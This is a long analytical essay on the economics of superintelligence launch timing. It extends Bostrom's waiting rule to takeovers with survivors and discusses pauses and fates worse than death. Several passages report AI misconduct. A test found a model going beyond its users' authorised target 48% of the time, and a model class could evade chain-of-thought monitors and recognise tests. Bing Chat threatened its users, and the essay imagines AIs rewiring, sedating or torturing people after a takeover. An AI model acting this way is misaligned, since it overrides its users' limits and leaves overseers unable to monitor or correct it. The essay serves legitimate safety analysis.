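Jones's figure is easy to adapt to a takeover with survivors. If a takeover kills half of the people alive, one percentage point of takeover risk is half a percentage point of mortality risk. Removing that percentage point of takeover risk is worth $50,000 per person, or about 2.5% of GDP a year over the two decades. This excludes the value of the medicine and freedom that survivors would go without.

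*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a higher figure for a world that can't halt AI development. Even on risk estimates near the bottom of the range among AI experts, a planner acting for everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But that calculation assumes the spending guarantees a good outcome, and it counts benefits into the indefinite future. Real research spending reduces risk by an unknown amount, so 10% is closer to a ceiling than to a recommended budget. Both calculations still count against step 6. People who cared only about themselves and their contemporaries would want to spend a lot on safety, provided the spending reduced the risk.

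### A better outcome is not yet a dominant choice

Ranking an aligned AI above being spared doesn't establish that safety work dominates neglecting it. In decision theory, one act dominates another if it does at least as well whatever turns out to be true, and better in at least one case. People can't simply choose the outcome. They can choose whether to do some piece of safety work, which may be unnecessary or may fail.

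The table shows the expected years of life for the average person in three possible situations, with v at 0.5.

| Situation | No extra safety work | Work alongside development | The same work, with a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI would be aligned anyway | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,366 |
| The work prevents a takeover | 700 | 1,400 | 1,366 |
| A takeover happens anyway | 700 | 700 | 684 |

If the money and researchers were free, safety work done alongside development would never do worse than no extra work, and it would do far better in the middle row. They aren't free, but on Jones's figures their cost is small compared with the gain. Safety work that delays development loses years in the first and third rows, so whether it is still the better bet depends on how likely the middle row is.

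Many kinds of safety work belong mainly in the second column. Researchers can study how a model reaches its answers while engineers build the next one. A company can guard its most capable systems against theft, or monitor what they do, without moving a launch date. Holding back a finished system for six months of tests belongs in the third column, as does a moratorium. Plenty of work falls in between, because safety teams compete with other teams for computers and talented staff. On Bostrom's figures, if a large safety programme slows a company down by a month, the average person loses nearly three years, and the programme has to more than make up for that loss to be a net benefit.

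Some safety work can also save time. Bostrom models tests that measure how dangerous a system is, so that developers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 years after superintelligence first becomes possible. The average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, yet people are about 3% better off by his measure. In another scenario, tests push the average launch back from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cut the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%, which also leaves people better off. The tests help because developers act on the results, so they would add much less if a company had already committed to a launch date.

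Safety work can also change when other developers launch. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, warns that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks than would make sense for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a developer will launch at a takeover risk of 30% but not at 40%. A new technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 25% would lead the developer to launch, creating a 25% chance of takeover in a year that would otherwise have had no launch. Living people might still gain, because the launch also brings forward a 75% chance of an aligned AI. But they might have gained more if the developer had used the technique and kept waiting, and the simple formula for a fixed launch date doesn't distinguish between these cases.

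### Chalk for a doomed climber

The table also assumes that safety work doesn't make a takeover worse if one happens anyway. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that this may be wrong. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her means she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

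Their argument about AI has the same form. They assume that a serious failure will happen, and suggest counting any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths as one. They expect the first failure to be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens. Safety measures make things worse, they argue, by postponing that failure until AI is more powerful. They don't extend this to safety in general, since clean scalpels don't help surgeons build more dangerous scalpels.

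Safety work might lower both p and v. Suppose it cuts the takeover risk from 20% to 15%, but the remaining takeovers come from more capable AIs that have less need to keep people alive. If v starts at 0.5, the work still benefits people as long as v stays above one third. A fall to 0.2 would leave them worse off than if the work had not been done.

The argument is strongest for people who think takeovers are survivable. If v is already 0, a fall from any height is fatal, and extra height can do more harm only if some outcomes are worse than death. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that extra height makes no difference once a fall is fatal, but they doubt that the damage from AI has such a maximum.

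The argument's weakest premise is that failure is certain. The paper defends this premise by noting that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder with each step, while damage takes no precision. It adds that if AIs did the safety work, brief lapses would still occur, and each would be more dangerous than the last. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever reach zero, but safety work can be worthwhile without eliminating the risk. It can improve the chance of success, which for people now alive would mean 1,400 years of healthy life.

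The climbing comparison also leaves out what happens after the first fall. A fall from four feet protects the climber from a worse one only if she then stops climbing or learns to climb better. After an early disaster, AI companies might fix the immediate fault and carry on, and the world would then suffer the large failure as well as the small one.

The climber is still a useful warning about one sort of safety work. Training a model to stop showing small signs of bad behaviour without changing its goals removes the warning signs but leaves the danger, so it shouldn't count as reducing p. A company that does this may then deploy a stronger model with more confidence than before.

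Other safety work raises v directly. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, especially if there are many rogue AIs and one of them stands to gain from releasing a pandemic. Measures against such attacks could save lives even if they didn't stop a takeover in the long run. Raising v by 0.01 adds 14 × p years per person, which is 2.8 years if p is 20%. With v at 0.5, cutting p by one percentage point adds 7 years, so prevention adds more per point. If p is 80%, raising v by 0.01 adds 11.2 years, which is more than the 7 years from prevention. People who think a takeover is both likely and survivable therefore have a strong reason to fund work on making one less deadly, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI safety as a low priority.

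### Could a generous AI close the gap?

The AIs that took over might be kind. They might want the distant galaxies for their own projects and be happy to cure people's diseases and leave them the Earth. A commenter on the essay *Bostrom Goes Unheard* objects that humanity would still get only a "tiny corner" of the future. That is a terrible loss to anyone who hopes for a vast human civilisation, but it matters much less on the person-affecting view, because a corner could be big enough to give each of the eight billion people alive today everything they would have had from an aligned AI. So v could in principle be close to 1 even if the AIs kept nearly everything.

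For a takeover to go well for people alive today, the AIs would have to care about nearly all of them, enough to avoid killing them during the seizure of power as well as afterwards. Wanting some humans to always exist wouldn't be enough. The AIs would also have to give people the lives those people want, instead of lives that fit the AIs' own idea of human welfare. An AI might think it generous to keep everyone healthy, calm and under supervision for a thousand years, but many of them would disagree.

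An AI with all these motives would be aligned in almost every way that matters to a living person, except that it would have seized power. Developers might produce such an AI if they gave it real concern for people but failed to make it accept human control. But if Soares is right that even slight concern is almost as hard to produce as full alignment, developers who could produce this much concern would have solved most of the alignment problem. A high v of this kind would result largely from safety research, so it can't show that the research was unnecessary.

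v is an average over all the kinds of takeover that might happen, so one generous kind also isn't enough to make it high. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of a large motivation to keep people alive. Suppose, very favourably, that a takeover is worth 0.95 in all those cases and 0.2 in the rest. The average is then about 0.43. For v to reach 0.9 with the same two values, about 93% of takeovers would have to be worth 0.95.

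Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects people to gain from trading with unaligned AIs, even if the AIs aren't generous. But trade protects people only while they own things and can refuse a bad deal, and after a takeover AIs could take whatever they wanted.

### Aligned with whom?

So far, "aligned AI" has meant one that serves everyone now alive. But the definition also allows for one that serves only its owners, and getting that instead of a takeover might do little for anyone else. One reader of Bostrom's paper asked why he assumes that everybody gets the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received it, the average remaining lifespan would rise by about four and a half hours. Bostrom acknowledges that who benefits, and how, may be connected with when superintelligence arrives, but he leaves most of those questions out of the paper.

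The formula can take account of this. Let a be what the launch is worth to the average living person if no takeover happens, on the same scale as v. Cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point then adds

14 × (a − v) years.

If the AI serves everyone, a is 1 and nothing changes. Suppose instead that its owners give full life extension to 1% of people and leave everyone else as they are. The average person then gets about 54 years, so a is 0.04. This outcome is slightly better than a takeover in which half of people die and the others live ordinary lives, but much worse than one in which half die and the others live for 1,400 years. If the takeover would be of the second kind, each percentage point cut from its probability would shorten the average person's expected life by 6.5 years.

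The outcome without a takeover is uncertain too. If the only possibilities are an AI that serves everyone and the stingy version, technical safety work helps the average person only when the first is at least 48% likely if v is 0.5, or about 6% likely if v is 0.1. Whom an aligned AI would serve therefore matters more when a takeover is more survivable.

In practice, a is probably higher than v, partly because the main argument for survivable takeovers also applies to human owners. If AIs might spare people because it would take so few of their resources, the human owners of a superintelligence might treat everyone's ageing for the same reason. Human owners also have families, friends and at least some ordinary sympathy, while nobody knows whether the AIs would have any sympathy. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper thought the rich were mostly selfish but happy to help the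 poor when it cost them almost nothing. Another replied that the powerful often want to feel superior, and that cheap medicine wouldn't change this. If rulers wanted people to suffer, the value of a could even be negative. But if needing few resources is a reason to expect a high v, it also raises a, and probably by more.

Depending on the owners' sympathy alone would be unwise. People have the most bargaining power before a launch, while companies still need their labour, electricity and political support. Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. His reason is respect for people's preferences, but such a requirement would also serve their interests, because a majority that could refuse a launch could demand a share of the medicine as a condition of agreeing to it.

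## Whether delay buys enough safety to be worth its cost in lives

A person can agree that an aligned AI is worth far more than being spared by a misaligned one, support every safety measure that causes no delay, and still want superintelligence as soon as possible. The two sides disagree about safety measures that take time. If researchers spend another year making a system safer, people will die during that year and lose whatever the system would have given them. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough to outweigh those deaths.

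### The waiting rule

Bostrom turns this trade-off into a rule for choosing a launch date. The rule uses the yearly probability of dying, or hazard, which is m₀ = 1/40 before launch (an average of 40 remaining years) and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. It also uses the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which each further year of work reduces the takeover risk. At 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and about 40% after two. The formula uses the continuous form of this rate, r = −ln(1 − rate), which is about 0.105 for 10%.

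In Bostrom's version a failed launch kills everyone. To add survivors, replace the takeover risk p with the *effective risk*, p(1 − v). If p is 50% and v is 0.5, the effective risk is 25%, and for the average person the launch is as dangerous as one with a 25% chance of killing everybody. A launch t years from now then gives the average person

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(1 − v)e^(−rt))/m₁

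years of life. The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The part after it multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by what the launch is worth.

It is easier to see what the formula does by asking whether to wait a little longer once a system is ready. Measure everything as a share of the 1,400-year prize. Waiting another year means a chance m₀ of dying first and losing the value of the launch. In return, the effective risk shrinks by a fraction r, and people get to live through the year itself, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or m₁. So waiting pays as long as

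r × effective risk + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − effective risk),

which is the same as

effective risk > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The best moment to launch is when safety work has brought the effective risk down to that threshold. Since the risk shrinks by a steady fraction each year, the wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(1 − v)(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the effective risk is already at or below the threshold, so there is no reason to wait. At 10% progress a year, the threshold is about 18.6%.

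One reader of Bostrom's paper worried that people who followed such a rule would never launch, because if they should wait three years now, they should still wait three years a year from now. That would be true if the risk stayed constant, but it falls during the wait, so after one year only two years remain.

### Survivors make waiting less attractive

The next table gives the threshold and the best wait at several rates of safety progress. Its values are calculated from the formula because one entry in Bostrom's own table for this model is wrong. A reader who repeated the calculation found that the wait at 95% risk and 1% progress should be about 31.4 years, not the 14.3 given in the paper.

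| Yearly safety progress | Effective risk above which waiting pays | p = 20%, v = 0 | p = 20%, v = 0.5 | p = 50%, v = 0 | p = 50%, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 5% | 32% | no wait | no wait | 8.8 years | no wait |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | no wait | 9.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 1 month | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.9 years |
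| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

People who want speed are right that the case for delay is weaker if a takeover is survivable, and it is much weaker if safety research reduces the risk by only 10% a year. A v of 0.5 halves the effective risk, which would take safety researchers 6.6 years at that pace, so the wait is 6.6 years shorter. Even a v of 0.1, about the most that Levin's estimate of lethality allows, eliminates the eight-month wait at a 20% takeover risk.

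Some of these waits also add very little to the average life. With p at 20% and v at 0, waiting the recommended eight months adds less than a year. The gain is much larger with p at 50% and v at 0, where the 9.4-year wait raises the average from 700 years to about 910. But if p is 50% and v is 0.5, the best wait raises it only from 1,050 years to 1,065. Someone who accepts those last numbers has no strong reason to argue for or against the delay.

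The chance of surviving a takeover has less effect on how long to wait when safety improves quickly. At 50% progress a year, a v of 0.5 shortens any wait by a single year. At 1% progress, hardly anyone should wait, even if a takeover would kill everyone, because the risk barely falls while people die of other causes. Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, and the longest waits come at intermediate rates. The rate of progress can therefore matter as much as the survivability of a takeover, though people argue about it much less.

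### What a year costs

When the risk is low, postponing the launch by a year reduces the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years in this model. Each percentage point of fully lethal risk reduces it by 14 years, so the delay has to remove about 2.4 points of that risk to break even. If v is 0.5, the delay has to remove about 4.9 points of takeover risk.

Delay does less harm when the launch is dangerous, because people who die while waiting would have gained less from it on average. At an effective risk of 50%, a year of delay reduces expected life by about 16 years.

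Barnett would accept a year's delay to reduce extinction risk by ten percentage points, but writes that a decade's delay to reduce it by one point would not be worthwhile. The model supports both judgments. Reducing extinction risk by ten points gains 140 years of life, four times what a year of delay loses. If the reduction were in takeover risk instead, the year's delay would still be worthwhile until v reached about 0.76. A decade of delay loses about 300 years of life, while a one-point reduction gains at most 14. To break even, the decade would have to eliminate an effective risk of more than 21%.

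The 34-year figure depends on an unrealistically high death rate, though. A hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die every year, or 200 million out of eight billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.78%. The model matches the average remaining lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most real deaths come late in life, so someone with 40 years left usually has less than a 2.5% risk of dying this year.

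Using the actual number of deaths, a year's delay shortens the average person's life expectancy by about 10 years. To make up for this, the delay must reduce a risk that would kill everyone by 0.7 percentage points, or reduce takeover risk by 1.4 points when v is 0.5. This correction applies only to short delays. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so a delay of several decades shortens life expectancy by about as much as Bostrom's model suggests.

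About 620 million people would die over ten years at today's death rate, and almost 1.8 billion would die if everyone faced a 1 in 40 risk of death each year. Barnett's estimate that a decade of delay would mean nearly a billion deaths lies between these figures. On any of the three, delaying a decade to reduce risk by one percentage point, as in his example, is a bad trade.

The correction makes a large difference to the amount of safety progress that would justify a short delay:

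| Effective risk | Progress needed if 2.5% of people die each year | Progress needed if 0.78% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% a year | 12% a year |
| 10% | 20% a year | 6% a year |
| 20% | 9% a year | 3% a year |
| 50% | 2% a year | 0.6% a year |

With a takeover risk of 20% and v at 0.5, the effective risk is 10%, and there is no reason to wait under Bostrom's hazard at 10% progress. If deaths stayed at today's rate, the best wait would be about four and a half years. Survivable takeovers weaken the case for delay, but Bostrom's smooth hazard exaggerates the loss of life from a short delay, and in this example that exaggeration affects the result more than survivability does.

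Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, pointed out that a new drug takes at least about seven years to win approval, and that trials and laboratory work would slow even a superintelligent inventor. This delay would reduce the value of early and late launches by almost the same proportion. If the cure arrived seven years after the launch, the threshold of 18.6% would move by about a tenth of a percentage point.

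Medical progress that doesn't depend on superintelligence has a much bigger effect. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then put off the launch for 50 years with a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. A reader made the fair complaint that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he admits that it could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied that technical progress on longevity had been slow so far, and that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up.

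### Old people and young people

A single launch date can't suit everybody. At 10% progress, someone with 60 years left should want to wait if the effective risk is above about 13%. For someone with nine years left, the threshold is about 51%. A year's delay reduces expected life by about 22 years for the younger person and about 146 years for the older one.

If v is 0.5, the younger person should want to wait when the takeover risk is above 26%. The older person should not want to wait at any takeover risk, because even a certain takeover would have an effective risk of only 50%. The possibility of surviving a takeover therefore widens the disagreement between generations about whether to wait.

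These figures are still based on a constant yearly risk of death for each person, so they understate the difference. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country already has the low yearly risk that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone. Such a person loses almost no expected life to delay as long as the launch still comes before they begin to age, so they gain from waiting whenever safety work is reducing the risk at all and v is below 1. Their grandparents may die during even a one-year delay.

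Illness and poverty matter in the same way as age, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off should make the date earlier. He doubts that concern for family changes much overall, since young people who would hurry for their parents' sake offset old people who would wait for their grandchildren's.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about 70 and that further years add little. On that view, the old have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose most of a normal life, so the best launch date is much later. He rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living even when they are ill, but weaker evidence of how much anyone values the thousandth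 year.

### Impatience and caution

Discounting usually lengthens the best wait, because most of the benefits of an early launch are centuries away and are heavily discounted, while the danger is near. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the threshold at 10% progress falls from 18.6% to 15.1%. The best wait at v = 0 rises from eight months to 2.6 years when p is 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years when p is 50%.

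Discounting can have the opposite effect if people survive a takeover. If a takeover would kill nobody but leave everyone to age, v is 0.03 without discounting and 0.56 at a 3% discount rate, so discounting shortens the best wait at a 50% takeover risk from 9.1 years to 3.6.

A better life after the launch also gives impatient people a reason to hurry. Bostrom calculates the best wait with a 3% discount rate, no survivors if the launch fails, and life twice as good if it succeeds. With safety progress of 10%, the best wait falls to zero when the risk is 20% and to 6.7 years when it is 50%. When he adds ordinary aversion to gambling with one's life, the waits rise to 1.1 and 8.4 years. This caution adds a year or two in these cases, so it matters less than the rate of safety progress.

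The choice of whose survival to protect makes far more difference. Bostrom describes an older rule for the survival of humanity as a whole, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. If that hazard is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and safety work reduces AI risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the risk at launch is about 1%. With an individual's yearly hazard of 1/40, the same rule gives about 19%, very close to Bostrom's own threshold. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore choose launch dates decades apart if one wants the species to last and the other wants to avoid dying of old age.

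### How fast is safety improving?

Barnett expects little from a pause because he thinks technologies become safer through wide use, and a pause would mostly interrupt the learning that comes from it. In terms of the waiting rule, he expects the rate of progress during a delay to be close to zero. If he is right, the rule's threshold is very high. With progress of 1% a year and Bostrom's hazard, the threshold is 69%.

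A commenter called titotal found this an odd argument for acceleration. If society learns to handle a technology as it spreads, a slower spread gives it more time to learn. Delaying a launch also need not stop the learning Barnett cares about, because hundreds of millions of people can keep using today's models while a company holds back a far more capable one. His argument is therefore a good one against withdrawing existing systems, but a weaker one against delaying the launch of superintelligence.

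Some of the recent evidence supports him. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target its users have authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds in normal use. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. This looks a lot like aviation, in that something went wrong, engineers worked out how to measure the fault, and the next model no longer showed it.

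If takeover risk had fallen as fast as that score, a wait of a few months would be enough for almost anyone. But a company can fix a fault it knows how to measure much faster than one nobody has noticed. A test with no failures also doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, since a model that fails 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing 100 trials in a row. And a model that stays within its limits on a hard task may have had little to gain by breaking them.

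Other findings about the same model suggest the opposite. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's safety overview, models in the Astra class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers told the model to try. The overview also finds that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Because Astra could evade the monitors, they are a less reliable way to check why it behaves better.

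Astra also mentions much more often that it may be in a test. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests less informative. It also quoted Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, who was "deeply worried" about the decline in monitoring and said that monitoring currently had no good substitute.

Häggström had raised the same worry more generally. He expects a misaligned superintelligence to understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, and he thinks growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, shows the beginnings of such awareness in current systems. Barnett calls deceptive good behaviour little more than a logical possibility. His confidence comes from watching models behave well, and the findings on Astra somewhat weaken that basis. They don't prove him wrong, because a model that recognises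 a test may behave just as well outside it.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if the system can recognise the test. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, starting with seven equally likely levels of risk between 1% and 99%. The average risk is 50% before any test and about 20% after one pass. If half of the failures turned into passes because the system recognised the test, one pass would lower the average only to about 40%. If the system always recognised the test, a pass would leave the average at 50%.

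The waiting rule depends on the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows. The 5% and 10% that Bostrom uses for the years before superintelligence are assumptions, and the scores that have improved fastest measure behaviour in tests, which is only loosely connected to the risk of a takeover. People who think progress is slow can still support a short delay if they also think the effective risk is substantial. At today's death rate and an effective risk of 20%, progress of 3% a year is enough to justify waiting. If the effective risk is as low as Barnett's 4.3%, progress during the delay would have to be about 14% a year, so his opposition to waiting is reasonable if his risk estimate is reasonable.

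### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology is ready and then slowing down before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety work to go best when researchers have the actual system to study. They can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their research. Until then, they must work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over.

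In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then at 25% a year for a year, at 5% for five years and at 2% after that. After 1.3 years, the risk is about half its starting level. The table applies the waiting rule to this scenario, counting only years of life and using his hazard of 1/40.

| Takeover risk when the system is ready | v | Best pause | Expected years without a pause | Expected years with it |
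|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.3 years | 1,120 | 1,215 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 3.6 months | 1,260 | 1,293 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.3 years | 700 | 1,002 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.3 years | 1,050 | 1,179 |

With p at 50% and v at 0.5, waiting 2.8 years at a steady 10% added only 15 years to the average life, while here a pause less than half as long adds 129. If Bostrom is right about the burst of progress, a survivable takeover removes most of the case for a long delay but leaves most of the case for a short pause at the end. At a 20% takeover risk, the short pause stops being worthwhile only when v reaches about 0.9.

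In the same framework, Bostrom finds that people would often do best to reach the technology early. In one scenario, the technology is five years away, safety progress until then is 5% a year, and the risk is 20%. In that case, the best launch date is 3.7 years ahead of schedule. People would skip the years of slow progress and spend 1.3 years making the finished system safer before launching it. This supports step 5 of the inference but not step 6, because the plan depends on what safety researchers achieve in those 1.3 years. Bostrom also doubts that anyone can change the arrival date much, so pausing before launch is the more practical half of his advice.

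Several readers disliked the plan. One compared it to driving at a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Another summed it up as building superintelligence as soon as possible and keeping it in a box until it is safe. The second remark points to a real gap in the model, which puts all the danger at launch. A system able to seize power after release might also be able to escape or deceive its testers during the pause, so researchers might be taking some of the risk in order to reduce the rest.

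The burst of progress is also an assumption. It rests mainly on researchers being able to study the real system, which is harder if the system recognises when they are studying it. If progress in the first few months ran at only 10% a year, there would be no reason to pause with p at 20% and v at 0.5, at least on Bostrom's hazard.

### Who could pause?

The simplest arrangement Bostrom describes is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator or treaty, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Bostrom writes that current leads are a few months long. That might cover the 3.6-month pause in the table, which applies when the takeover risk is moderate and many would survive, but probably not the 1.3-year pause, which applies when the danger is greater.

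Governments could hold a pause for longer. Bostrom worries that a national moratorium would exempt the armed forces, and that this could move the work into secret programmes with less oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. An international ban with good verification might avoid this, but the ban could become permanent because developers would have nowhere to continue. He sees more promise in a limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

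He lists many other ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If work on chips and algorithms continued, capability might jump suddenly when the pause ended. One reader answered that most of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms and last until people agreed it was safe to go on. This is true, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the chance of getting a bad one. Many of the items count much more against early or incomplete pauses than against a short pause between finishing a system and deploying it.

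A short pause might also become a long one. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. This could happen even if everyone acts rationally, because the people who control a launch are unlikely to be very old or very ill. Most of them could personally wait for decades, and so could their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and that the danger is greatest if a single company or an international body controls the date. The old and the sick would have the most to lose from each extension, but few of them would have a say in the decision.

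## The risk of treatment worse than death

In Bostrom's models, people either get very long lives after a launch or die. Survivors of a takeover may be better off than the dead but worse off than they would have been under an aligned AI. Some might also be left alive in conditions worse than death. For them, v would be negative, and a small chance of this outcome could outweigh a large chance of ordinary survival.

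A reader called cousin_it, commenting on Bostrom's paper, objected that large numbers of people might end up in inescapable servitude. The reader thought such outcomes typical of near misses at alignment, in which an AI comes out almost as intended. Another reader answered that servitude has an economic purpose, which disappears once machines do every job better than people. The reply was that the motive is powerful people's desire to feel dominant, not economics. Kings, for example, made their subjects call them "Your Majesty", which produced nothing. Asked for details, cousin_it suggested that rulers might force people to act out wars, breed them selectively or sell them to each other, but admitted having no specific scenario in mind.

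The economic answer is right that a ruler with robots doesn't need forced labour, which makes mass servitude less likely, but survivors could still be mistreated for other reasons. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann 2018) distinguishes suffering that someone causes deliberately from suffering that is a by-product of some other aim, and gives experiments on minds that can suffer as an example of the second. An AI that wanted to understand human psychology might run such experiments on people, however good its robots were. Deliberate cruelty doesn't depend on profit, so replacing human workers wouldn't remove that risk either.

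### Are such fates too exotic to count?

Bostrom limits his paper to "mundane" considerations, meaning those that most educated people would understand and not find outlandish once they accepted the technology. He sets aside "arcane" ones, such as simulation theory, aliens, trade between superintelligences and infinite ethics. One reader assumed he had left out extreme suffering because it was arcane, though his list doesn't mention it. Another objected that fates worse than death "are hardly arcane", since they happen every day. This reader added that medicine able to repair bodies cell by cell would also let people inflict far worse injuries than they can now.

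The second reader has the better case. It takes no exotic theory to see slavery and torture as possible, and an AI that can keep patients alive for 1,400 years can also keep prisoners alive that long against their will. A model that includes the benefits of life extension should also include this risk.

Threats between superintelligences are closer to what Bostrom calls arcane, but so are some of the reasons for expecting AIs to spare people, such as trade with aliens. The work Bostrom cites for his 100% figure includes these reasons. Someone who counts exotic reasons for AIs to keep people alive should also count exotic reasons to hurt them. Ignoring both would also be consistent, but the case for survival would then rest almost entirely on whatever regard the AIs themselves have for people.

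### Goals about people that go wrong in training

AI models learn from human writing and human judgments, so almost everything they learn involves people. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt allows that this might give a misaligned AI goals about people, though not the goals its developers wanted.

Brian Tomasik gives two examples of such near misses in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In the milder one, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills space with minds that have severe depression or anxiety. For people already alive, the equivalent might be an AI that runs their lives by a faulty measure of welfare and, for example, keeps them sedated so that they never report distress.

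In the harsher example, an AI has a perfect description of what people value, but an error flips a plus sign to a minus, so the AI brings about whatever people value least. Tomasik calls this a toy case and hopes it is unrealistic, since engineers can add checks against such errors. But he notes that people do make them. During the 2016 US election, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer meant to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which did harm that a reply of gibberish would not have done.

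There is some evidence that hostile dispositions can appear by accident. The *Model Persona Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent extreme suffering caused by AI, points to Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that briefly threatened its users. Other models have turned malicious after being trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences or learning to cheat on their training tasks. The group's explanation is that language models learn bundles of traits that tend to occur together in their training text, so strengthening one trait can bring out others.

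These cases show that a chatbot can acquire a nasty character that nobody intended. But such a chatbot is far from an AI that takes over the world and keeps wanting to hurt people, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. Greenblatt thinks such lasting motives are improbable because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of people alive now. One of his readers guessed that an AI with distorted goals about humans would nearly always create crude simulated humans that constantly praised it. In that case, people alive now would more likely be replaced than tortured.

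### Changes to people's minds

Bostrom imagines superintelligence curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing lost neurons. An AI that could do this could presumably also change what a healthy person wants. If it had learned in training to seek approval, it might rewire people to approve of it, and if it expected them to rebel, it might make them docile. This is conjecture. Very advanced medicine seems likely to bring this ability, but no experiment shows that an AI would use it this way.

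People also disagree about how bad such a change would be. One of Bostrom's readers imagined the head of an AI company as emperor of a luxurious utopia in which everyone had been brainwashed to thank him for eternal life. The reader thought this was arguably far better than the present world, with its death and suffering. Greenblatt's definition of death would probably include this brainwashing. The emperor's contented subjects would do very well on Bostrom's measure, which counts years of life and their quality. Jan Kulveit, another reader, objected that this measure ignores many things existing people want, such as living in a world they understand. Anyone who agrees with Kulveit should place little value on contentment that an AI has instilled.

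Greenblatt already counts unwanted changes of this kind as deaths, so adding them to his 50% lethality would count them twice. But his definition includes changes that people would consider worse than dying, and these should score below 0, the score for a death. Suppose 5 of those 50 percentage points are outcomes as bad as an aligned outcome is good. The highest possible v then falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

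### People as hostages

An AI might hurt people, or threaten to, because someone else cares about them. Baumann suggests the sides in an escalating war could threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes to make their opponents yield. Greenblatt also mentions threats, made either by the AI that took over or by another party that pays it to carry them out. He thinks they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, but finds it unclear why anyone would bother with a group as powerless as the surviving humans.

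An AI would most likely treat survivors worse than death for the same reason it might have kept them alive, which is that someone else cares about them. If aliens would pay an AI to spare humans, the AI could ask for more by threatening to torture them. If one of several powerful AIs was fond of people, its rivals could threaten to hurt them to put pressure on it. If nobody cared about people, they would be worth little as hostages, but they would probably be dead already.

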